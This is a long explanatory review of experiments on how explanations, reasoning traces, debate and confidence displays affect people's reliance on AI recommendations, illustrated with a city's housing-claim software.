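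Other medical experiments have had mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the system's prediction and to 88.5% when a heatmap was added, but the second gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors, who named skin diseases from photographs. The doctors were harder to mislead than the lay people, and they gained most from the prediction without an explanation.

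Dermatologists have done better with explanations designed around the features they look for themselves. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), such explanations raised their trust and confidence but did not significantly raise their accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) did find a significant rise in accuracy when the same 76 dermatologists saw an explanation with the prediction rather than the prediction alone. Their experience made no clear difference to how much they gained. As with the pooled results, higher accuracy does not by itself show that they rejected more of the system's errors.

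Doctors can also lose accuracy by ignoring good advice. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, asked 125 radiologists, other doctors and medical trainees to look for bleeding in 50 head scans. Each person read every scan three times in separate sessions: without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction and annotations on the scan. Rejecting correct advice harmed their performance more than accepting wrong advice did. With annotations, they rejected correct advice less often. The annotations helped most on difficult scans that showed bleeding.

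The advice was right on 80% of the scans, according to *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026), a summary of the version published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Participants therefore had four times as many chances to reject right advice as to accept wrong advice, which may partly explain why underreliance did more harm. This could change with a system that was wrong more often.

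Yesil also reports that correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 1.84, compared with reading the scan without AI. For a doctor who was right on 80% of scans alone, that would mean about 88%. This improvement combines the effects of the advice and the annotations. Because it covers only scans on which the system was right, a hospital choosing between plain and annotated advice would also need to compare how often doctors reject each kind when it is wrong.

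## What written justifications and reasoning traces did in experiments

Unlike a heatmap, which only marks part of a picture, a written justification gives reasons for an answer, and a language model can write a fluent one whether or not the answer is right. In the used-car experiment, written justifications led people to accept more of the model's correct recommendations but didn't clearly help them reject the wrong ones. Other recent experiments have varied the task, the tone and length of the text, and whether it gives arguments for one side or two.

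### Opposite results on puzzles and legal questions

The experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, which used picture puzzles and law school admission questions, first appeared in *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). That version concluded that fluent explanations raise confidence without reliably raising accuracy, and that on the puzzles they substantially reduce people's ability to recover from the model's errors. The revised version reports the same recovery rates for the puzzles, but the difference in recovery between written explanations and predicted probabilities is just short of statistical significance (p = .055). The first version gives the same value for its test of recovery as for its test of accuracy, so one of the two is probably a mistake.

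Written explanations helped people a great deal on the law questions, but on the puzzles they did not make people significantly more accurate than the prediction alone did.

| Task and support | Right predictions followed | Errors recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Law questions, prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
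| Law questions, explanation by the model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Law questions, explanation by experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Law questions, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The rise in confidence was measured in the 27 people who answered each puzzle three times. They saw written explanations in one block of puzzles and heatmaps in the other, and the result combines the two, so it is not specific to written explanations. The explanations also did not help people spot the model's errors. In the 206 cases where someone's first answer differed from the prediction, accuracy stayed at 33.7% after the explanation if the prediction was wrong, and fell from 64.8% to 62.0% if it was right. People's confidence in their first answer mattered more. The least confident adopted the model's answer 82% of the time, and the most confident 36%.

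Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations helped with the law questions but not the picture puzzles because a verbal explanation suits a verbal problem, whereas someone solving a picture puzzle has to translate sentences back into shapes. That is plausible, but the explanations also differed in how many options they covered. For the law questions, the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to comment briefly on each of the four possible answers. Participants saw its output unedited, so when the model chose wrongly, they could still read its comment on the right answer. For the puzzles, the researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to explain only its best choice, in three or four lines.

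Nobody has tested these two reasons separately. The recovery rates are also hard to compare between tasks, because a person who rejects a wrong prediction and guesses has a one-in-three chance of being right on a law question but only a one-in-seven chance on a puzzle. Each group had only 20 people, so the law result needs repeating with other questions before anyone builds a review around it.

### Arguing harder for one answer

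If prose works mainly by persuasion, more persuasive prose should change people's decisions more. Marusich and colleagues tested this with their cases about incomes and school courses. They had GPT-4o explain its predictions in three styles: neutral, persuasive and extremely persuasive. A fourth group saw the prediction alone. The researchers expected accuracy to fall as the text became more persuasive.

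It did not fall or improve with any style of explanation. People followed the model more often when they read an explanation, most clearly when the text was neutral. The increase was borderline with the persuasive text and smaller still with the extreme one, whose exaggerated and manipulative language may have put people off. Toning down the model's language would therefore not have removed the increase.

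An unplanned analysis suggests why accuracy did not change. Explanations raised acceptance of wrong predictions at least as much as acceptance of right ones. Participants took longest to decide after reading the extremely persuasive text. About 23% of the people who read either persuasive version were more accurate than the model, compared with about 31% of the others, though this difference could be due to chance.

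Since participants had no way to confirm the answers, the experiment says little about prose that directs a reviewer to a document.

### What people get from a reasoning trace

A reasoning trace is usually much longer than a justification and includes false starts. Since a model writes it before the answer, it might show difficulties that a polished justification would leave out. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared the two on mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow the vocabulary but rarely solve the problems.

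Each person judged eight answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four groups also saw either the model's full trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. The last column below gives d′, calculated from the two acceptance rates.

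| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 0.16 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 |

The acceptance of wrong answers can also be worked out from two other figures in the paper. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that people accept. When half of all answers are wrong,

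wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

This gives about 53% for the answer only, 55% for traces, 58% for the one-sided argument and 47% for the two-sided one. By this calculation, people who read traces accepted slightly more wrong answers than people who saw only the answer, whereas in the table they accepted slightly fewer.

The paper's tables do not support its abstract's claims about reasoning traces. According to the abstract, traces and one-sided arguments raise acceptance whether or not the answer is correct, and only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In the tables, people who read traces accepted about as many wrong answers as people who saw only the answer, and many more right ones. They were as accurate as people who read two-sided explanations, and their d′ was slightly higher. The share of accepted answers that were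 wrong, which the paper calls "false trust", was highest (47.3%) among people who saw no explanation, although the paper states that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased it.

The experiment is also too small to rank the formats. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers. The two-sided group accepted 7 percentage points fewer of them than the answer-only group, but the margin of error on that difference is about 14 points, and it would be wider if it accounted for the similarity among each person's judgements. People shown traces accepted about 15 points more of the right answers, which only just exceeds the margin of error. People shown the one-sided argument accepted wrong answers most often, which fits the results of other experiments, but this experiment alone can't establish that effect.

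Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. Participants rated 83.0% of the one-sided arguments helpful, though a different model had written them afterwards, compared with 56.5% of the actual traces. They accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they did not, but their judgements were right less often when they found it helpful (55.8% compared with 66.7%). Perhaps a confused trace often accompanied a wrong answer, and readers noticed the confusion even when they could not follow the physics. If so, a tidy summary might remove a useful warning. But this comparison relies on participants' own ratings, so the problems with helpful traces may have differed in other ways from those with unhelpful ones.

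Full traces take more effort to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants found raw DeepSeek-R1 traces more mentally demanding and frustrating than summaries, explanations written afterwards, or traces that a program had constructed to be correct. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people looking for mistakes in traces complained that the traces were long, repetitive and hard to follow from premise to conclusion. Several of them searched the web or used their own knowledge to check a step.

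Readers also find some faults much harder to see than others. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave people reasoning with deliberate flaws and found that they rarely detected omissions, possibly because readers supply a missing step without noticing. Participants who agreed with the answer and reported more trust also detected fewer errors. In the housing claim, a trace might add every transfer correctly but leave out the check for whether one of them was a loan. Each line would match the bank statement, so to notice the omission the officer would need to know what else the trace should have covered.

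### Whether better models write more useful justifications

To test whether this problem disappears as models improve, researchers need a score that does not reward a justification simply because the model is usually right. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of verifiability that groups answers by whether they are right and whether a reader judged them correctly without the justification.

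| | Reader misjudged the answer alone | Reader judged the answer alone correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is wrong | v_FP | v_TN |
| Answer is right | v_FN | v_TP |

Each v is the share of correct verdicts in that cell once a reader has the justification. The balanced verifiability score is their average:

v_bal = ¼ × (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP)

If readers with the justification reach the correct verdict on 30%, 80%, 70% and 100% of the four kinds of answer, in the order of the formula, the score is 0.70. A reader who accepts everything gets 0 for both kinds of wrong answer and 1 for both kinds of right answer, so the score is 0.5, the same as for guessing, even if the model is right 90% of the time. The score gives as much weight to a few difficult errors as to many easy correct answers.

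Zhu and colleagues first followed two small open models through training. The models became far more accurate, gaining up to 56 percentage points on primary school arithmetic, but the verifiability of their justifications barely changed. Preference training, the stage based on people's ratings, made some errors harder to spot. For one model, readers caught 71.7% of the arithmetic errors in the v_FP cell before this stage and 60.2% after it.

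They then compared seven models of different strengths on five sets of questions. The more accurate models tended to have lower scores, mainly because readers did worse on the models' wrong answers. The researchers suspect that fluent writing makes errors more convincing. Strong models may also no longer make obvious mistakes, so the remaining ones would be hard to spot however the model explained them. Comparing identical errors with different justifications could distinguish between these two causes.

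Nearly all of these readers were language models. In the human test, 19 undergraduates judged answers to school math competition problems. They were right 83.6% of the time with the answer alone and 80.9% with the justification, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They had passed a placement test and could solve many of the problems themselves, so they needed less help than Palod's participants. Model readers that answered without reasoning first were right 55.0% of the time with the answer alone and 84.8% with the justification. A justification may therefore be most useful to a reader who has not worked through the problem, but the human results provide no evidence of this.

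The researchers next rewrote justifications without changing the answers. Numbered steps, formal wording and simpler language all lowered the score on primary school arithmetic and had mixed effects on other tasks. Two other methods that brought in outside information did better.

For mathematics problems, a model compared the justification with several alternative solutions and rewrote it to mark where they disagreed. This raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08 for each of the three models tested. The method did not work reliably for factual questions, where the alternatives may all repeat the same false claim. For those questions, the researchers had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check each claim separately, then inserted the resulting doubts into the text. This raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09.

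Language models also did the judging in these tests, so nobody yet knows how much the rewritten texts would help people. A model that can check every claim, as the second method requires, could perhaps have answered the question itself. A city could check its housing claims without such a model. It could compare each transfer in the justification with the bank's record and print any mismatch beside the relevant sentence.

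### Putting the evidence beside the justification

*Show me the evidence* tested what people do when they can open the sources on the same screen. In the experiment, which is also a chapter of the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 208 people assessed an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, such as whether a windmill ever generates as much energy as it took to build. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants had up to five minutes per claim and could use the verdict or choose to do more research.

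All participants saw the system's certainty as a percentage and could open two documents. One group also read a justification of the verdict, and another read an explanation of what raised or lowered the system's certainty.

| | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| No written explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Justification of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
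| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

How often people used the verdicts did not differ statistically significantly between the three groups. All three distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones about equally well (d′ close to 1.0), and better than any group did on the engineering problems. People with no written explanation did this by reading the documents.

Written justifications led fewer participants to open everything, presumably because the text had already summarised it. Participants seem to have lost little by skipping some of the material in this experiment. But the 4-point difference in wrong verdicts used between people with and without a justification has a margin of error of about 8 points, so a modest loss remains possible. The risk would be greater if the summary left out the passage that contradicted it.

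Some participants reported that comparing the explanation with the documents exposed mistakes, because the two did not match. A justification is useful here because it states what the system took from the evidence, so the reader can check whether the evidence contains it. The researchers had made the comparison unusually easy by providing two short documents a click away. They also chose the question deliberately, because in a pilot where people judged the claims themselves, participants concentrated on the documents and largely ignored the AI.

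### Arguments from two sides

Presenting both sides might help even when readers have no documents, because each side has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. Researchers studying how people could supervise very capable AI systems have proposed a stronger version called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and reply to each other before a judge decides.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on unfamiliar facts about science and technology. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only explored whether such flight was feasible. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 with three turns of up to 100 words each, and then chose again. In a comparison group, participants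 could question a single copy, which argued for a true statement in some sessions and a false one in others.

Accuracy rose significantly with debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%. With the single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although it made people more confident.

The debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had balanced each group so that about half its members held a false belief about the wider topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. If the debate had only confused everyone into guessing, that would still have produced almost 9 points of the 16-point gain. With about 90 judges, the final 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing or than the 48.8% with a single adviser.

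Two other groups are a useful check because they started near 50% and read the same kind of debate before discussing it. One rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and the other from 50.5% to 54.3%. Neither rise was significant after correction for the number of tests, but all three groups rose, so debate probably helped somewhat.

Discussion added nothing in the first of these groups and little in the second, where people deliberated with two language models. When the researchers instead combined individual judgements by a confidence-weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. They calculated this from answers participants had already given, so a test with real panels would be worthwhile.

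Earlier results were mixed, according to Carro and colleagues. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023, debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could draw on a text that the judge could not see. In a 2025 experiment by Rahman and colleagues on controversial claims, human judges started from a higher baseline and improved less than those in Carro's study. Results with language models as judges have varied by model. In Carro's study, Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate after reading debates, but the drop was not statistically significant.

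One explanation from Carro and colleagues is that debate helps most when it gives the judge information they lack. This would fit the law questions, where the comments on every answer told people something about the option the model had rejected. It also suggests a limit, since an officer can read a lively debate about how to count income and still wrongly refuse the claim if neither side mentions the sister's letter.

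Debate also differs from an ordinary review because the judge starts with two statements and no recommendation. The experiment therefore measures how people revise their own beliefs and doesn't give an error detection rate. Palod and colleagues' two-sided explanation is closer to what a reviewer would see, but a single model wrote both arguments and neither side replied to the other. An organisation that wants to use either format should test it with its own recommendations, including some where the argument for the wrong answer is better written.

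### Choosing a format

The choice depends mainly on whether the reviewer can check the steps with the documents at hand and in the time available. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) points out that presentation also matters, because a reader has to find a doubtful step before checking it.

| What the reviewer can do | What to show |
|---|---|
| Check each step against a record | A short list of steps, each next to its source, with any mismatch marked |
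| Follow the reasoning but not look up the facts | A brief comment on every possible answer, including those the system rejected |
| Neither | No one-sided justification. Arguments for and against may help a little, but the case needs an outside check or a reviewer who can do one |

The first row has the best support, from experiments with mazes, circuit boards and fact-checking. The second rests mostly on one small experiment with law questions. For the third, the evidence against one-sided prose is stronger than the evidence for two-sided prose, and neither format raised people's accuracy far above chance. A full trace can stay available for those who want it, but a reviewer with a queue of cases is unlikely to read it.

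For the housing claim, the software should list the transfers it counted, each beside its line in the bank statement, and state what the decision would be if the €400 were a loan. It doesn't need a paragraph arguing for the refusal. The city can find out which row applies by giving a few officers recommendations it knows are wrong and asking them to point to the faulty step. If the officers can't find it with the file open, they can't check the steps, even if the text seems clear to the people who designed it.

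## Showing how uncertain the system is

An officer who can find the faulty step in any claim still doesn't have time to check every claim, and so needs to know which ones to open. Confidence figures are meant to help the officer choose. Suppose the city can choose between two versions of its housing software, both right on 80 claims in 100. The software now picks one of four outcomes (full support, partial support, refusal, or a request for more documents), so even its best choice can be more likely wrong than right.

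| | One figure | Two figures |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence shown | 80% on all 100 claims | 95% on 75 claims, 35% on 25 |
| Where the 20 errors are | Anywhere | About 4 in the 75 claims, about 16 in the 25 |
| Errors an officer sees by opening 25 claims | About 5, choosing at random | About 16, choosing the 35% claims |

Both versions are perfectly calibrated, but only the second discriminates between right and wrong recommendations.

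### Measuring calibration and discrimination

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, the same measure as in the puzzle experiment. With the answers grouped by confidence, the formula is

calibration error = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − accuracy|

It is 0 for both versions. A version that showed 95% on every claim would have an error of 0.15.

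The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = Pr(right one higher) + ½ × Pr(tie)

An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The one-figure version scores 0.5, since every pair is a tie. In the two-figure version, 89% of the right recommendations show 95% and 81% of the wrong ones show 35%. The right recommendation has the higher figure in 72% of pairs, and another 26% are ties, so the AUROC is about 0.85.

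Calibration still matters for deciding how much time to spend checking. If the second version showed 60% and 50% instead of 95% and 35%, its AUROC would stay at 0.85, but its calibration error would be 0.30. The earlier officer needs 10 minutes to redo a claim and considers an accepted error as bad as 30 minutes of work. With the accurate figures, a check is worth up to 1 minute on a 95% claim and 13 minutes on a 35% claim, so a 3-minute check makes sense only for the 25 claims at 35%. With 60% and 50% shown instead, the officer would check all 100 claims.

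Language models' confidence is often well calibrated but only moderately good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reviewed earlier work on factual questions and found that AUROC, a measure of this separation, was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5%, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. That share would be about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and would fall below 5% only at 0.95 or more.

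In a review, those answers would not be lost, but the reviewer would spend time opening them. How much time also depends on where the errors fall. The two-figure software has an AUROC of 0.85 too, but an officer who opens its 25 doubtful claims checks only about 9 of the 80 right recommendations. The city therefore needs to count errors at each confidence level on its own claims, as well as calculate an overall score. Much of the evidence that Yona and colleagues reviewed comes from models of the GPT-4 generation, so the figures for current models may be better.

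### Confidence as a number

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, was an early test with human participants. In its first experiment, 72 people predicted incomes with help from a model. Showing the model's confidence changed which predictions people relied on, as the researchers had hoped, but it did not make their decisions more accurate.

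Zhang, Liao and Bellamy suggest that accuracy also depends on whether people know something that can make up for the model's errors. An officer who opens a claim because the confidence figure is low may do no better than the software if the file contains only the form it has already processed, but can correct the mistake if the file also contains the sister's letter. This may be why confidence seemed more useful in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, where people were about as accurate as the system and adding explanations to the confidence figure brought no further benefit.

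People also discount the probabilities an AI gives them. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), participants responded too weakly to the AI's predictions. One of the researchers told MIT IDE that participants overrode the AI even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true. They seem to have underreacted mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information.

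The same participants put in less effort when the AI was confident. If the confidence is well calibrated, this is a sensible way to save time, but it leaves the AI's confident errors unexamined. In the two-figure software, an officer who never opens a claim marked 95% will miss about 4 errors in every 100 claims, however skilled they are.

### Confidence in words

A chatbot is more likely to express doubt in a phrase than in a percentage. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested such phrases in a preregistered experiment. In it, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often. They also got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still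 accepted some.

Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The difference between impersonal and first-person phrases could be due to chance, so this doesn't establish that first-person phrases work better. Kim and colleagues recommend testing the exact wording with users before releasing a system.

Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured this effect for various opening phrases.

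| Opening phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

"Pretty sure" and "pretty confident" mean nearly the same thing, but they are 32 percentage points apart. All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the exact order is uncertain. Even so, varying a model's wording for style may unintentionally change how much people rely on it. The city could allow only three or four phrases and state what share of the recommendations made with each phrase is correct.

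Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of its uncertainty a model conveys to readers. In two sets of experiments, 301 people saw questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They did not see the probability the model assigned to its answer. The table shows AUROC values for the models' usual explanations.

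| Model and questions | Model's own probability | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but their text conveyed little of this difference. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy.

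The second set of experiments varied the length of the explanation and the confidence of its wording. Longer explanations made readers more confident in the answer but no better at judging whether it was correct. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only a phrase such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", a difference that could easily be due to chance. A reviewer who feels reassured by a thorough answer may therefore be responding to its length.

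Steyvers and colleagues then selected the responses whose wording matched the model's probability, with "I am not sure" on the least certain answers and "I am sure" on the most certain. With these responses, readers' calibration and discrimination both improved. But as in the income experiment, knowing which answers to doubt was not enough for readers to correct them. They did not get more of the multiple-choice questions right, since most of them knew little about the subjects. Across these experiments, readers chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

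Those models are now several generations old, and Yona and colleagues cite evidence that newer reasoning models express their confidence better. They want models to hedge according to their own uncertainty, so that "I am uncertain" would mean the model might well give a conflicting answer if asked again. A developer can test this by repeating the question. However, such hedges give no warning when a model makes the same mistake every time. In the puzzle experiment with GPT-4.1, hedges based on the model's uncertainty gave people no benefit beyond a precise description of the piece.

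Reviewers also need to know how the system calculates its uncertainty. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people checked a language model's answers to medical questions, with uncertainty shown at different levels of detail. Several participants complained that they did not know how the system had calculated its certainty, which made the figures hard to use. Opinions were more divided about uncertainty marked on individual pieces of the text. Many people checked the answers even when no uncertainty was shown, because they already knew AI makes mistakes.

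### Sets of possible answers

A system can also show every answer that remains plausible. Conformal prediction is a method for choosing these sets so that they contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. It works with any model that can score the possible answers. For the housing software, the city would proceed as follows:

1. Collect 99 past claims that the software did not learn from and whose right outcomes the city knows.
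2. Give each claim a score of 1 minus the probability that the software assigned to the right outcome. A high score means that the right outcome seemed unlikely to the software.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1) × (1 − α)⌉, where n is the number of claims, α is the acceptable rate of misses, and the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 99 and α = 0.10, k is 90. Call the 90th smallest score q.
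4. For each new claim, show every outcome for which 1 minus the probability is no higher than q.

If q is 0.85, the software shows every outcome with a probability of at least 15%.

| | Full support | Partial support | Refusal | More documents | Set shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim A | 3% | 2% | 94% | 1% | Refusal |
| Claim B | 31% | 8% | 52% | 9% | Refusal, full support |

The method works because a new claim's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among the 99 old scores. In 90 of those places it is no higher than q, so the set includes the right outcome. The software's probabilities do not have to be well calibrated, but poor ones make the sets larger, possibly too large to be useful.

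The guarantee assumes that new claims resemble the old ones, which stops being true if the rules change. It also holds on average over all possible samples of 99 claims, so with any one sample the true rate could easily be 85% or 94%. And it doesn't apply to each kind of claim separately. If a fifth of the files contain letters, the sets could include the right outcome for 98% of the other files and only 58% of the files with letters, and the average would still be 90%. For the same reason, an officer who sees a single outcome can't assume that it has a 90% chance of being right.

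Trials with people have had mixed results. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), a preregistered randomised trial, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues found that people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets with the same coverage guarantee. This suggests that sets help more when their size varies with the model's uncertainty.

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues found a less consistent benefit in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024). On easy images, people shown conformal sets did no better, and sometimes did worse, than people shown the model's top answer or a fixed number of top answers. There is little room to improve on easy images, and extra options may distract someone who would have been right anyway. The sets were most useful for images unlike the model's training images, especially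 when the sets were small.

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2024), a study with 2,751 participants, found that people performed better when they had to choose from the prediction set than when they could also choose something else. But a reviewer who must choose from the set cannot correct the system when the right answer is missing from it. For the housing software, such a rule would also be hard to reconcile with Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires that overseers be able to disregard a high-risk system's output.

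### Taking the reviewer's own confidence into account

A calibrated probability can still mislead someone who has their own information. Suppose the software gives the chance that a claimant qualifies for support, and the officer first notes whether they think the claimant is likely to qualify. The table shows how many claimants turn out to qualify.

| | Officer leans towards paying | Officer leans towards refusing | All claims |
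|---|---|---|---|
| Software gives 80% | 25 of 30 (83%) | 7 of 10 (70%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Software gives 60% | 19 of 20 (95%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |

The software's figures are perfectly calibrated. But among the claimants the officer leans towards paying, those given the lower figure are more likely to qualify. This could happen if the software gives 60% to claims with an unexplained transfer, and the officer leans towards paying because a letter proves the transfer was a loan. An officer who trusted higher figures more, as most people would, would misjudge which of these claimants were more likely to qualify.

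*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies decisions under human-alignment, a condition that rules this out. It means, roughly, that the outcome does not become less likely when both the system's confidence and the person's confidence go up. One way to achieve it is to calibrate the system separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the example, the software would show 83%, 70%, 95% or 25%, depending on which way the officer leaned.

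An earlier experiment, *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025), tested the idea with 703 people playing a card game. They tended to make better decisions when the AI's confidence was better aligned with their own. A card game has known odds and gives people many similar decisions, but in an office the city would have to collect officers' first opinions on many claims and repeat the work as the officers changed.

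The adjustment also depends on people being more confident when they are more likely to be right. If an officer is equally sure about every claim, that confidence gives the software no useful information. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) therefore looks at ways to calibrate people's confidence in their own answers. The overconfidence in the fact-checking experiment suggests that this could matter as much as improving the AI's figures.

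### When the person and the system agree

Reviewers often treat agreement as a sign of confidence. An officer who has reached the same answer as the software will naturally feel surer of it, but how much surer the officer should be depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each is right 80% of the time on claims with two possible outcomes. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time. When they agree, the chance that they are right is

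0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04) = 94%

If they share every error, they always agree and are still right only 80% of the time.

| Correlation between their errors | Claims on which they agree | Right when they agree | Software errors on which they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 of 100 | 94% | 16 of 20 |
| 0.5 | 84 of 100 | 86% | 8 of 20 |
| 1 | 100 of 100 | 80% | 0 of 20 |

An officer who rechecked only the cases where they disagreed with the software would find most of the errors in the first row and none in the last. Agreement would seem equally reassuring in both rows, and the last row would produce fewer awkward disagreements.

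People who treat overlapping evidence as if it were independent show correlation neglect. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, modelled what this does to decisions made with AI. They describe each side's evidence by its log odds, the logarithm of the chance of one answer divided by the chance of the other. A person who ignores the overlap combines the two as

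ℓ = ℓ_H + β × ℓ_A

where ℓ_H is the person's evidence, ℓ_A is the AI's, and β is the weight that the person gives the AI. An 80% chance is the same as odds of 4 to 1. If the person and the AI both have evidence this strong for the same answer, full weight (β = 1) gives odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. That is correct if they used different evidence. If they used exactly the same evidence, the odds should stay at 4 to 1.

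The model also covers cases where the evidence is partly shared. Let λ be the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. For two equally capable parties, the best rule multiplies both terms by 1 ÷ (1 + λ). If half of the evidence is shared, each term is multiplied by two thirds, and the combined odds are about 6.3 to 1, or 86%.

A person who ignores the overlap can be less accurate with an AI system than without one. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), an earlier model of this kind, found that a weak AI does harm when enough of its information repeats what the person knows. In Kong and colleagues' version, a person who ignores overlap and gives the AI full weight risks losing accuracy when λ is above 0.5. For example, if an officer is right 80% of the time and already knows 90% of the AI's evidence, any AI that is less than about 77% accurate makes the officer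 less accurate.

The predicted loss is small, though. Under the same formulas, this officer's accuracy at full weight would never fall below about 78.6%. In a review, the false certainty may do more harm than the double-counting itself, because an officer who feels 94% sure is less likely to open the file than one who feels 80% sure.

Kong and colleagues applied the model to an existing experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with GPT-4o or a small Llama model. They used 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 people. People's accuracy rose from 61.2% alone to 82.4% with AI. With GPT-4o, people reached 85.1%, while GPT-4o alone would have reached 88.4%.

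The main problem was that people gave the AI too little weight. The estimate of β was 0.285, a little over a quarter of the ideal weight. The data ruled out complete neglect of the overlap, but there was too little overlap to estimate how far people took it into account. The estimates of λ were 0.07 for GPT-4o, 0.13 for Llama, and about 0.20 for mathematics questions with the two AI systems combined. For someone who gives the AI so little weight, the model predicts harm only when λ is above about 0.86.

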